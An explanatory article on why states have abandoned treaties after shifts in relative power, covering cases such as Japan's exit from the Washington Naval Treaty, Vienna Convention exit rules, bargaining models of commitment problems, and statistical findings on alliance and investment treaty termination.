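# Historical agreements abandoned after sharp changes in relative power

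## Treaties, relative power and the cases compared

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. The parties' relative power, meaning each one's military, economic and technological strength measured against the other's, often changes while a treaty is in force. A state can grow richer every year and still lose relative power if its partner grows faster. Several of the best-known broken agreements failed after relative power had shifted, including Germany's disarmament after the First World War and many of the treaties between the United States and Native nations.

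On 29 December 1934 the Japanese ambassador in Washington, Hirosi Saito, brought Secretary of State Cordell Hull four documents, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Bingham)*. One was a notice ending Japan's part in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which held the fleets of the main naval powers to fixed proportions. The notice, reprinted in the *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), invoked Article XXIII and gave 31 December 1936 as the treaty's last day in force. In the accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that Tokyo wanted to end the "ratio system" and replace the treaty with a new agreement. Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, regretted the decision but accepted that any nation has the right not to renew a treaty.

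In the 1984 Sino-British Joint Declaration, Britain agreed to return Hong Kong and China promised the territory autonomy. On 30 June 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lu Kang, told reporters in Beijing that the declaration was a historical document with no practical significance. Britain had reaffirmed its commitment to the treaty the day before, as CGTN's *Sino-British Joint Declaration on HK 'no longer has realistic significance'* (2017) reported. Lu gave no notice of withdrawal and no date for it. Ku (2017), in *Grammar Matters*, thought the ministry's official English version might disown only the arrangements for the years before the handover. The linguist Victor Mair objected in Language Log's *Grammatical analysis versus accuracy of translation in international affairs* that the translators had carried that limit over from an earlier sentence. Lawyers could not agree on whether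 China had withdrawn from anything, whereas nobody disputed what Japan had done or when it would take effect.

### What a treaty binds a state to do, and who enforces it

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules. It came into force on 27 January 1980 and has 119 parties. The United States signed it in April 1970 but is not a party. The U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971) contains the president's request for consent to ratify, which the Senate has never given. Most of the departures in the table below also happened before 1980, so the Convention serves here as a standard for assessing them, not as the law that the leaving states broke. It is a reasonable standard because judges treat much of it as custom, which binds states whether or not they signed. In the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning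 the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), a dispute over dams on the Danube, the judges applied the rules on termination to a treaty that Hungary and Czechoslovakia had concluded before either ratified the Convention.

Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* requires parties to perform every treaty in force in good faith, a rule known as *pacta sunt servanda*. Article 27 bars a state from using its domestic law to justify failing to perform a treaty. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no duties for states that are not parties to it unless they consent.

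International law has no police, and its courts generally need the consent of both sides to hear a case, so enforcement falls mostly to the injured party. The judges in The Hague heard the Danube case because Hungary and Slovakia, Czechoslovakia's successor in the dispute, had signed a special agreement to bring it. If one side commits a material breach of a two-party treaty, Article 60 allows the other to suspend or end the treaty. The injured state may also take countermeasures, which are acts that would be unlawful if they did not answer an earlier wrong. It must aim them at the wrongdoer, first call on it to stop or make amends, and keep them in proportion. After Hungary abandoned its share of the works, Czechoslovakia diverted the Danube on its own territory and took 80 to 90 per cent of the water, essentially for its own benefit. The court found this disproportionate and therefore unlawful,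 although Hungary had broken the treaty first.

A state must also have the means to retaliate against a breach. Nzelibe's *The Breakdown of International Treaties* (2018) compares trade treaties with investment treaties. A government that raises tariffs in breach of a trade treaty can expect its partner to raise tariffs in return. A developing country that seizes foreign companies' property in breach of an investment treaty faces no matching response from a rich partner such as the United States, whose constitution forbids it to do the same. The reasoning also applies to military power, though that is not Nzelibe's subject. A party that could once have responded to a breach with a blockade or an invasion may have no way to respond thirty years later.

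### The routes out

Any failure to perform a treaty is a breach, and a breach can be secret, partial or accidental. The ways in which stronger or strengthening parties have got out of agreements altogether are more specific, and they often overlap:

- Loss of enforcement. The treaty stays in force on paper, but one party stops keeping it and the other no longer has the means to compel it. In law this is a plain breach.
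- Override by domestic law. A legislature passes a statute that conflicts with the treaty, and officials and courts at home follow the statute. The usual American word is abrogation, the ending of treaty obligations by one party's own act. Because of Article 27, the duty toward the other party survives.
- Repudiation. A party openly refuses to be bound, with no legal right to leave. Article 60 classes this as a material breach.
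- Notice under the treaty's own withdrawal clause, the article on how, and after how much warning, a party may go. Withdrawal and denunciation are two words for the same lawful act.
- Renegotiation. The parties change the terms or replace the treaty by consent, as Articles 39 and 54 allow at any time. Consent may follow a good deal of pressure.
- The claim that the treaty is spent. A party argues that the treaty has done its work, or that the conditions behind it have disappeared.

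The legal scholar Laurence Helfer (2005) argues in *Exiting Treaties* that lawful exit differs from breach in six ways. Exit is public, while many breaches are hidden. It can give the leaving state more influence, since a threat to leave may bring the other parties back to negotiations. Because exit is lawful, the remaining parties lose the right to respond in kind and can only try to exclude the leaving state from the treaty's benefits. It may involve different domestic actors. On the usual American view, a president can withdraw from a treaty without Congress, while Congress can violate one by statute. Exit also affects a state's reputation differently. Finally, the option to exit affects the original negotiations, because governments will promise more if they know they can leave. A state that tries to exit without meeting the treaty's conditions remains a party, and is in breach once it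 stops performing.

Helfer argues that a state that gives proper notice and explains itself shows some respect for the rules, but that quitting a major treaty may damage its reputation more than breaking a single promise within one. He also describes how the United States and the European Communities used withdrawal to renegotiate from a position of strength. They left the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which gave developing countries special benefits, and joined the new World Trade Organization, so that developing countries had to accept the new package.

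### When the law allows exit

Under Article 42, a state may end or leave a treaty only under the treaty's own provisions or under the Convention. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 presumes that states may not leave, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, a state must give twelve months' notice. Helfer reports that scholars still dispute how far this presumption reflects custom, and that states under enough pressure have left anyway. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization in the previous decade. They rejoined within a few years and accepted the fiction that they had only paused their membership.

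A state that relies on one of the Convention's grounds must notify the other parties, give its reasons and, except in special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. If any party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement. Termination frees the parties from future performance, but under Article 70 it does not affect rights and situations the treaty has already created.

Two grounds matter most where power has shifted. Article 52 makes a treaty void if a party obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter. The Charter dates from 1945, so the rule is of little use against treaties that stronger states imposed in the nineteenth century.

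The other ground is fundamental change of circumstances, in Article 62. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed. A party cannot use this ground against a boundary treaty, or where its own breach caused the change.

The Danube case shows how hard this test is to meet. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977, as communist states, to build a joint system of dams. Hungary stopped work in 1989 and on 19 May 1992 announced that the treaty would end six days later. It cited profound political change, the project's falling profitability, new environmental knowledge and new environmental law. The International Court of Justice rejected these grounds, both singly and together. Political conditions had mattered when the parties made the treaty,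 but they were not closely enough tied to its purpose, which was energy, flood control and navigation. The new environmental knowledge was not wholly unforeseen, and the treaty had articles that let the parties take account of it. The judges wrote that the plea should apply "only in exceptional cases". By eleven votes to four they held that Hungary's notice had not ended the treaty. They also found that breaches by both sides had not ended it, since otherwise any state could escape a treaty once both parties had broken it.

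A change in relative power alone probably never will qualify under Article 62 if the fall of communism did not. It changes what a party could get without the treaty, while Article 62 concerns how far the party's obligations have changed. Japan's naval limits, for example, were no heavier in 1934 than in 1922.

States still make the plea. Bar and Bench's *Unilateral Abeyance* cites China's termination of its 1865 treaty with Belgium as an early example. In April 2025 India told Pakistan that population growth, clean energy needs and other changes justified holding the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 "in abeyance", a status that the Convention does not mention. A court of arbitration has since ruled that India's position does not limit the court's power to hear Pakistan's claims.

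### Measuring relative power

The broadest measure of power is economic output, usually gross domestic product, because it limits what a state can spend on arms over the long run. Military spending is a closer measure of usable strength, and counts of soldiers, ships or warheads are closer still. The Correlates of War project, a long-running collection of data on states and wars, averages a state's share of the world total on six indicators: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military personnel and military spending. An index like this measures power in the industrial age better than in a contest over software or satellites.

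A force ratio compares forces of the same kind, but it means little until one knows where they are and what else they have to do. The Washington treaty allowed the United States, Britain and Japan battleships and battlecruisers in the proportion 5:5:3, so Japan could have 60 per cent of American strength. But the United States had two oceans to guard. With half its fleet in the Atlantic, it would have had 2.5 in the Pacific on the same scale, against Japan's 3. Hull defended "equality of security" against Japan's demand for equality of armament, arguing that countries have different defensive needs.

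Expected power can matter as much as present power because treaties last for years. Suppose one state has half its partner's output and grows at 7 per cent a year while the partner grows at 2. Its output catches up in under fifteen years, about halfway through a thirty-year treaty. Both governments can foresee this when they sign, so the stronger one has reason to fear that its partner will later want to leave the treaty. This is a commitment problem, in which one party cannot rely on another's promise because the other will later have reason to break it.

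A shift in power before a departure does not prove that the shift caused it. Helfer lists other triggers, such as new preferences among domestic interest groups or a treaty body that has taken on new functions. Nzelibe argues that treaties are most likely to break down if they passed with little domestic opposition, because no interest group fought for them and none will defend them. He draws his evidence from investment treaties and the International Criminal Court, and contrasts them with trade agreements, which he considers more resilient. That contrast has looked weaker since 2019, when the United States' blocking of appointments left the World Trade Organization's appeals body unable to hear cases.

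### Rising, recovering and dominant parties

A rising party gains on partners that were ahead of it when it signed, and it tends to object to terms that fix its old rank. Japan in 1934 and China in 2017 are examples. A recovering party signed in defeat or weakness and wants back what it lost, often arguing that it never freely agreed. Russia in 1870 and Germany in 1935 are examples. A dominant party was already at least an equal when it signed, has since grown relatively stronger, and finds that the treaty restrains it while giving it little in return, as the United States did with Native nations and later with Russia.

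The labels are rough, because Japan in the 1890s was both rising and recovering, while the Ottoman Empire in 1914 was doing neither. The Ottomans abolished foreigners' privileges when the European powers that might have stopped them were at war with one another.

| Agreement (leaving party) | Date agreed | Date abandoned | What had shifted | Route out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaties with Native nations (United States) | 1778–1868 | Piecemeal, mostly in the nineteenth century | Settlers far outnumbered Native nations, which had lost their European allies | Loss of enforcement |
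| Medicine Lodge treaty with the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache (United States) | 1867 | 1900 | The US Army had ended armed resistance on the southern plains | Override by domestic law |
| Black Sea clauses of the Treaty of Paris (Russia) | 1856 | 1870 | Prussia had defeated France, an enforcing power | Repudiation, then renegotiation in 1871 |
| Arms limits in the Treaty of Versailles (Germany) | 1919 | 1935 | Germany was recovering; the enforcing powers disagreed | Repudiation |
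| Washington Naval Treaty (Japan) | 1922 | Notice 1934, effective end of 1936 | Japan had built close to its limits; the United States had not | Notice |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (United States) | 1972 | Notice 2001, effective 2002 | The Soviet Union had dissolved | Notice |
| Unequal treaties (Japan) | 1858 | 1894, effective 1899 | Japan had modernised its army and its courts | Renegotiation |
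| Capitulations, foreigners' legal and tax privileges (Ottoman Empire, then Turkey) | Sixteenth century onward | 1914, settled 1923 | The European powers were at war; Turkey later won its own | Repudiation, then renegotiation |
| Extraterritoriality, foreigners' exemption from local courts (China) | 1843 onward | 1943 | Britain and the United States needed China as a wartime ally | Renegotiation |
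| Joint Declaration on Hong Kong (China) | 1984 | Statement of 2017, effect disputed | China's economy had gone from smaller than Britain's to over four times its size | Claim that the treaty is spent |

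## Why a change in relative power can undo an agreement

A party that has gained power relative to its treaty partner can ask for better terms, and the partner often has good reason to grant them, because a confrontation would harm both. Yet parties still abandon treaties. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) raises the same problem about war. Because fighting harms both sides, there is nearly always some settlement that both would have preferred, and an explanation of war has to show why they failed to reach it.

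In his example, two players can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. They can also fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each player on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. A treaty is like such a split because each party could abandon it and fight.

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains how large, rapid shifts in power can ruin bargains of this kind. His models and Fearon's involve many rounds of offers. The simplified version below has one shift in power, followed by one decision by the stronger side. It also adds a penalty for breaking a promise, an idea from Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998).

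### When breaking a deal pays

Two parties share a stake worth V, such as a territory or a market. Instead of keeping to the agreed shares, the stronger side can force a contest, which it wins with probability p. The winner takes the whole stake, and each side loses c in the contest. The contest could be a war, an arms race or a trade war, since each harms both sides and has an uncertain result. The side that breaks the deal loses a further amount, F, from the damage to its reputation and the cooperation it forfeits.

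Suppose that the shares matched p at signing, so that a side with an even chance of winning got half. If p later rises, the treaty still gives the stronger side its old share, while a contest offers it the new p times V, less c and F. Breaking the deal pays once:

(rise in p) × V > c + F

Suppose the disputed stake V is worth 100, the loss from fighting over it, c, is 10, and the stronger side's chance of winning, p, rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A contest is now worth 80 − 10 = 70 to that side, while the treaty gives it 50. The treaty therefore holds only if the penalty for breaking it, F, is at least 20. If p had risen only to 0.6, a contest would have been worth 50, the same as the treaty, and no penalty would have been needed.

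The starting terms matter as much as the later shift. Powell calls a state dissatisfied when it would get more by fighting than it gets from the status quo, and a party that signed in defeat may be close to that point from the start. Suppose such a party had a 0.4 chance of winning but had to accept a share of 30. With F at 20, it would break the agreement once p passed 0.6, a rise of 0.2. If it had received a fair share, it would take a rise of 0.3.

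F can change too. In Fearon's 1998 model, a deal holds when each side would lose enough future cooperation by cheating. This is more likely if the parties care about the future and can spot violations quickly. A lopsided deal is less likely to hold, because the side with the worse terms has more to gain by cheating. Fearon treats the side that would suffer less without a deal as the more powerful one, and expects it to be less willing to tolerate bad terms. Growth may therefore both raise p and lower F. Suppose p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, which makes a contest worth 20 more than before. An F of 20 would still be enough to keep the deal in place, but if growth has also cut F to 5, the stronger side will break it.

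Withdrawing from an agreement by giving notice also changes F, because the state avoids retaliation in kind but, according to Helfer, may damage its reputation more than a single breach would.

### The commitment problem

A shift in power that both sides foresee can undo an agreement before the shift happens. Fearon's 1995 model covers this case. Suppose the stake is an income of 100 a year, and both sides value each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's, which makes the stream worth 1,000 today. A contest costs each side a one-time 100, and the winner keeps the stream permanently. Party A has a 0.5 chance of winning a contest this year and a 0.8 chance from next year on.

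A permanent equal split would be worth 500 to each side. But from next year A can demand 90 a year, and B will do no better by fighting. The most A can offer B today is all of this year's 100, followed by 10 a year, which is worth 190 in total. Fighting today is worth 400 to B, which is half of 1,000 less the cost of fighting. So B fights, although both sides would have preferred the equal split.

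Both sides in this example understand their situation correctly. B cannot rely on A's promise to go on taking half, because B knows A will have reason to break it next year. Fearon writes that the declining state attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it does not expect to be attacked. He finds this fear among German leaders in 1914, who expected Russia to press harder in the Balkans as its army grew. A Russian promise of restraint would have been so plainly unenforceable that there was no point in making it. He thinks the fear made Berlin more willing to risk a war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

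Under Powell's general condition, bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus the parties save by not fighting. If a contest destroys a tenth of the stake and both sides are patient, a sudden rise in p of more than about 0.11 is enough. If the same rise is spread over many years, the shift in any one year may be too small to make bargaining fail.

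The party losing power may therefore be the one that leaves a treaty or refuses to sign it. It may also ask for compensation in advance. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an interest in giving up some sources of its new strength, and he interprets the territorial "compensation" of older European diplomacy this way. The other remedy is a large F. In the example, A's promise becomes believable if A would lose at least 200 by breaking it.

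### Why parties leave when better terms exist

In the single-decision version, with V at 100, c at 10 and p now at 0.8, a contest is worth 70 to the stronger side and 10 to the weaker. Both would do better than in a contest under any new terms that give the stronger side between 70 and 90. If F is above zero, the stronger side would settle for somewhat less than 70. With these numbers, the parties should renegotiate, so an exit needs further explanation.

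One possible obstacle to agreement is a stake that the parties cannot divide. Fearon mentions the quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which set off the Franco-Prussian War, but he doubts that indivisibility is often the real obstacle, since states can pay each other or trade one issue against another. Powell points out that they could also draw lots. A draw that gave the stronger side a 0.8 chance of the whole stake would be worth 80 to it and 20 to its partner, more than the 70 and 10 they could expect from fighting. But the loser of the draw would get nothing, so it would do better to fight. Powell concludes that the problem with indivisible stakes is again that neither side can credibly promise to accept the result.

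An agreement may also fail because the weaker side does not believe that power has shifted. If it still puts p at 0.5, it expects 40 from a contest and will let the other side have no more than 60. The stronger side will not take less than 70 (leaving F aside), so no division satisfies both. Fearon's example is the run-up to the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win and made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not convince Russia by announcing how good its army was, because the Russians had no reason to believe it, and explaining the war plan would have ruined it. Fearon adds that a rising state may seek a fight to show its strength. Leaving a treaty could serve the same purpose with less loss, though he does not discuss that.

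Hard bargaining can also end in withdrawal. A party that expects new terms to last for decades has a lot to gain from holding out for a better deal. In an illustration by Fearon, the better deal is worth 20 per cent more than the worse one. The standoff can then last a year on average if governments discount the future at 10 per cent a year, or two years if they discount it at 5 per cent. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, the United States and the European Community let deadlines set by the US Congress pass three times while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. In such a standoff, a party may give notice of withdrawal to press the other side, and the treaty lapses if neither gives in.

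Governments also have rivals at home. Fearon remarks that leaders who need a domestic consensus for every new offer may find new offers very hard to make. Powell goes further and shows that leaders may choose a fight that is bad for their country if it helps them stay in office. To adapt his model to the numbers above, suppose that a government's supporters get 80 per cent of whatever the country holds while the government is in power, and 20 per cent once it is out. Signing even the best new terms, worth 90 to the country, gives the government an even chance of staying in power, so its supporters can expect 45. A contest is worth only 70 to the country, but if defying the foreign power raises the government's chance of staying in power to 90 per cent, its supporters can expect about 52.

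Status is harder to fit into the model, which has no term for rank. A government may care more about the rank a treaty gives it than about the quantities, as Saito's objection to the "ratio system" suggests. A better ratio would still assign it a rank, and paying it to accept a lower rank might only confirm that rank. Perhaps status is best treated as indivisible, which would make it an exception to Fearon's doubts about indivisible stakes.

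Finally, the weaker side may expect any concession to lead to further demands. In 1939 Stalin wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they feared he would use the islands to press for more, and Fearon suggests that this fear may have led to a war that both sides wished to avoid. In the numerical example, a concession that raised p from 0.8 to 0.95 would lower the weaker side's expected value from a contest from 10 to minus 5. The weaker side would then have to accept almost any later demand.

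Powell reports Fearon's result that concessions do not lead to war if each is small and shifts power only a little, because the parties can keep adjusting. War can follow when a concession, such as control of a mountain pass, makes p jump. How large the jump must be depends on which side makes the offers. If the dissatisfied side makes them, any jump can be enough, but if the satisfied side makes them and a contest destroys a tenth of the stake, p has to jump by about 0.11.

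Powell also uses the 1930s to argue that better information does not always prevent war. Britain and France made concessions partly to find out what would satisfy Hitler. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, Britain grew more certain that concessions would not satisfy him, and preferred to fight.

### When the stake grows

The breaking condition depends on V as well as on p. If V rises to 1,000 while c stays at 10 and F at 20, a rise in p of more than 0.03 makes breaking the agreement worthwhile. Few governments could measure relative power that finely. An agreement over something that nobody yet wants can therefore look secure and fail soon after the thing becomes valuable, with hardly any change in military strength.

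Renegotiation also gets harder. If p is 0.8 and we ignore F, the terms that suit both sides now run from 790 to 810. The range is still 20 wide, but that is 2 per cent of the stake, down from 20 per cent. If the two sides' estimates of p differ by more than 0.02, no terms will satisfy both.

Fearon accounts for this by defining cost relative to what the parties could gain. So it matters whether costs grow with the stake. In Powell's models they do, because fighting destroys a fraction of whatever the parties are fighting over.

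| Stake (V) | Cost of a contest (c) | Other losses (F) | Breaking pays if p rises by more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 0.30 |

Military costs plausibly rise with the stake, since both sides will commit more when more is at stake. It is less clear why a state's reputation, or its trade with the other party, should become more valuable just because one treaty now covers something more important. The fourth row may be the most realistic, and in that row the deal is still much weaker than it was.

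### What the model leaves out

The model compares breaking a deal with keeping it after p has risen, but it leaves out the option of waiting, which might serve the stronger side better. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that the models of Fearon and Powell imply that rising states will never go to war, because peace lets them go on gaining. Yet Germany and Japan went to war as rising states in the Second World War. For arms treaties, part of the answer is that the treaty itself may hold p down, so a party may have to leave before it can grow stronger.

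The model also has only two parties. A state's chances in a contest often depend on whether third states join in, so p can change suddenly when an ally drops out, even if neither party's own strength has changed.

The model also leaves out the cost of keeping a deal in force. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war". The side enforcing a treaty faces a similar expense, and may stop paying it even if relative power (p) has not changed.

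Chance also plays a part, which no condition of this sort can capture. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin landed heads. The same probably applies to exits from agreements. A large rise in p puts a treaty at risk but doesn't determine whether or when it will fail.

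The model's most serious weakness is that nobody can observe F directly. After a treaty fails, one can always say that F was too small, so the model can be tested only across many treaties. Fearon warns that such tests face a selection effect. Governments seldom bargain seriously over terms they expect the other side to break, so the treaties that exist are mostly ones whose signatories thought they would hold.

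## What data on broken and terminated treaties show

Every agreement in the table of cases failed, so the table cannot show how often a shift in power breaks a treaty. Estimating that requires a large set of agreements, including ones that held. Military alliances offer the best such set, because scholars have recorded the start, terms and end of hundreds formed since 1816.

### How often states keep their promises

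Brett Ashley Leeds's *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) found that states in alliances from 1816 to 1944 honoured about 75 per cent of their commitments when war came. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) extended the data to 2003 and found a rate of 50 per cent. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds's *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (2025) updated the data again and found a rate of about two-thirds over two hundred years. It also found lower reliability after 1945, particularly among alliances with more than two members, though a few closely related cases explain that drop. The estimates depend heavily on coding rules, such as what counts as keeping a promise.

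These estimates cover only alliances that were tested by war. *Measuring alliance reliability*, from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI), objects that this leaves out alliances that deterred attack. Attackers also have reason to choose victims whose allies look unreliable, so the alliances in the sample are probably less reliable than the rest. FFI mentions a recent finding that the United States fulfilled none of its alliance commitments after the Second World War, although most American alliances have endured.

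*Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) examines how alliances end, whether or not war comes. The figures here are from that manuscript; the final version appeared in 2007 as *Terminating Alliances*. The sample is 304 alliances between two states, formed between 1816 and 1989 and followed to 2001. Of these, 105 (34 per cent) ended in violation, meaning that a member broke a major provision or abandoned the alliance before its scheduled end. Members renegotiated another 75 (25 per cent), changing their wartime obligations. A further 47 ran to their scheduled end, and 33 ended because an outside power took away a member's independence. The other 44 were still in force in 2001 or had been replaced by a new pact with the same main obligations.

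The sample covers about 3,900 alliance-years, so the violation rate was just under 3 per cent a year. If that rate held steady and nothing else ended an alliance first, the chance of a violation within thirty years would be a little better than even. This is only a rough base rate, since fragile alliances probably break early and leave sturdier ones behind, and it applies to alliances in general, whether or not power has shifted.

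The coding rules also leave out some relevant exits. If a member declines to renew an alliance when its term runs out, Leeds and Savun count the alliance as fulfilled. By that rule, Japan's departure from the Washington Naval Treaty would not be a violation, because Japan timed it for the first date on which the treaty could end.

### Which changes come before a violation

Leeds and Savun measured power by each state's share of the world total on the Correlates of War index. They counted a shift once either member's share had moved more than 10 per cent from its level at signing, so a state that went from 5 per cent of the world total to 5.6 or 4.4 would qualify. They reached the same conclusion with thresholds from 5 to 30 per cent. Morrow (1991) had already linked power changes to the end of alliances, but looked at change within five-year periods. Leeds and Savun compared each year with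 the year of signing, which fits the theory better because an alliance's terms reflect the balance of power when the parties agreed them.

Leeds and Savun estimated hazard rates, which are roughly the chance that an alliance still standing will end in a particular way in the next year. They estimated separate rates for violation and renegotiation, so that a factor could affect one and not the other. The rate for the two endings combined was 88 per cent higher after a shift in power. The table shows each ending separately, using percentages calculated from Leeds and Savun's coefficients. Each row holds the other factors constant.

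| Factor | Rate of violation | Rate of renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Either member's power has shifted since signing | 154% higher | No clear effect |
| Either member's political institutions have changed | 76% higher | No clear effect |
| Either member faces much less outside threat | No clear effect | 67% higher (weak evidence) |
| Either member forms a new outside alliance | 119% higher | About six times as high |
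| One member is a democracy, compared with none | 55% lower | No clear effect |
| One major and one minor power | 59% lower | 46% lower |
| The agreement also covers non-military cooperation | 62% lower | No clear effect |
| The alliance is a formal treaty needing ratification | No clear effect | 60% lower (weak evidence) |
| The agreement sets its own duration | No clear effect | 168% higher |
| One step up in peacetime military coordination (three levels) | 102% higher | No clear effect |

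Violations were about two and a half times as frequent after a shift in power, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 4.6 times. Renegotiation showed no clear increase, which fits poorly with bargaining theory. Leeds and Savun had suspected that renegotiation might rise alongside violation, because a threat to leave can win better terms. The estimates are too imprecise to prove that the changes in violation and renegotiation differ. The pattern for the 39 renegotiations that weakened the parties' obligations looked more like the one for violations, but the researchers thought there were too few cases to support a conclusion.

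Shifts in power are also only one of several changes that matter. Leeds's earlier study found that changes in power and in how a state makes policy both strongly predicted failure to honour an alliance in war. Leeds and Savun admit that the large effect of new outside alliances is probably misleading, because some states look for new partners after deciding to drop an old one. Their result for falling threat depends on where they set the threshold.

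The study also cannot show whether the rising or the declining party tends to leave, because Leeds and Savun analysed each alliance as a whole. They did so partly because each former ally has an incentive to blame the other for the failure. Their reasoning allows for either party leaving, since a state that has grown stronger needs its ally less and one that has grown weaker is less useful to its ally.

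### What makes agreements harder to break

The lower half of the table concerns the penalty for breaking a deal. If some features raise that penalty, agreements with them should fail less often at the same level of change. Linking military promises to other cooperation, such as trade or a territorial settlement, fits this idea best, because leaving then means losing those other benefits too.

A fixed term had no clear effect on violation, but it made renegotiation much more frequent. Koremenos, whose work Leeds and Savun draw on, argues that governments unsure of an agreement's future value include finite terms, escape clauses or provisions for renegotiation. Formal ratification did not clearly make violation less likely, even though one would expect breaking a ratified treaty to have worse consequences than breaking an exchange of notes. If anything, ratification made the terms harder to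 change.

Surprisingly, alliances between a major and a minor power were less likely to be violated, even though Leeds had found that major powers were more likely to break their commitments in war. Morrow's explanation is that the major power provides security and receives something non-military in return, so both sides would lose if the alliance broke. If he is right, unequal power at signing endangers an agreement less than a later change in power. It is also surprising that alliances with close peacetime coordination were violated more often. Leeds and Savun have no clear explanation, but suggest that some ambitious pacts break down over their own provisions before they are working. Syria and Libya, for example, agreed on complete military integration in 1980, but the plan soon failed because they disagreed over how to carry it out.

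Researchers disagree about whether democracy makes states more reliable treaty partners. Leeds and Savun argue that democratic leaders cannot change course easily and face voters who may punish them for breaking agreements. *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, published by the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, instead attributes reliability to geopolitical context and opportunities to renege. A democracy that rarely has a chance to gain by breaking an agreement will look reliable regardless of its political system.

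All the design findings share a weakness, because governments choose these features and friendly governments may be more likely to link issues. Leeds and Savun acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of a clause from that of the circumstances that led governments to adopt it. Adding a trade chapter to a treaty between suspicious rivals might have much less effect than the 62 per cent in the table suggests.

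### How far alliances resemble other treaties

An alliance is a promise to act together against outsiders, whereas most of the treaties in the case sections divide something between the parties, such as land, legal authority or permitted numbers of warships. A rising party to one of these treaties can gain by taking a larger share from its partner, while a rising ally may just need its partner less. The alliance data therefore support the general claim that changes in power unsettle agreements, but they do not test whether the stronger side breaks them to get a bigger share. Leeds and Savun also excluded pure non-aggression pacts, which require only restraint. Arms limits are closer to those pacts than to alliances in this respect.

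The data also miss quiet non-compliance. Leeds and Savun treat an alliance as continuing, even after an apparent violation, if both governments still describe it as in force. Kenya had a defence pact with Ethiopia but took no active part in Ethiopia's war with Somalia in 1977–78. The two governments reaffirmed the pact afterwards, so it counts as unbroken. By the same rule, a treaty that a stronger party ignored for decades while claiming to honour it could count as intact.

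The power measure records only whether a member's share has passed a threshold, so it treats a modest drift the same as a collapse. Over a long alliance, many states will pass the threshold in one direction or the other. A plan to break an agreement may also cause a rise in measured power, because the index counts military spending and troops, and a government that intends to leave may arm first.

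Investment treaties provide a check from a different field. Most of them let foreign companies sue the host government before international tribunals. The comparison covers 2,623 bilateral treaties over 1962 to 2019. In most pairs, the initially weaker party is the country that invested less abroad at signing. Changes in power are measured by the two countries' relative gross domestic product.

Lawsuits give the weaker party a reason to want change, but they made a treaty more likely to end or change only where that party had caught up economically. If its output had grown by about 40 per cent relative to its partner's, one more lawsuit raised the yearly chance of the treaty ending or changing by about 0.2 percentage points. South Africa had gained roughly 40 per cent on Germany when it ended their 1995 treaty in 2014. Where relative output had shifted tenfold, the effect was about 0.6 points.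 A change in relative power had no consistent effect by itself, which suggests that it lets a party act on a grievance it already has.

Here too, lawsuits had a stronger effect on one-sided termination when the initially weaker party had caught up, but their effect on renegotiation was no stronger. Renegotiation was more likely when the initially stronger party had faced lawsuits itself, had grown quickly or had a capable bureaucracy. Apparently, the initially stronger party can renegotiate when it wants to, while the initially weaker one often has to leave the treaty to get any change.

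Even so, many governments with a grievance stay in their investment treaties. Argentina had faced 62 lawsuits, more than any other country, but had ended none of its treaties and renegotiated one. Ecuador denounced many between 2008 and 2010 but at that time kept the one with the United States, an important economic partner. Leaving also brings limited relief, because a typical treaty protects existing investments for 10 to 15 years after it ends.

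### What leaving costs

Helfer suggests that withdrawing from a treaty may damage a state's reputation generally. If so, other governments should become warier of making agreements with that state, even if they never belonged to the treaty. Schmidt tested this in *Damaged Relations*, using every ratification of and withdrawal from a multilateral treaty recorded in the United Nations Treaty Series. He compared how often two groups, the treaty's remaining members and states that had never belonged to it, ratified agreements with the leaving state before and after it left.

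After a state withdrew from a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7 to 8 per cent fewer treaties with it. Schmidt found no significant effect on non-members. He concludes that states learn from their own dealings with a partner, so a broken commitment harms cooperation only with the states that experienced it. The effect was larger when the withdrawal attracted more public attention. It appeared in security, economic, human rights and environmental cooperation, and spread further from one field to another when the withdrawal had greater material consequences.

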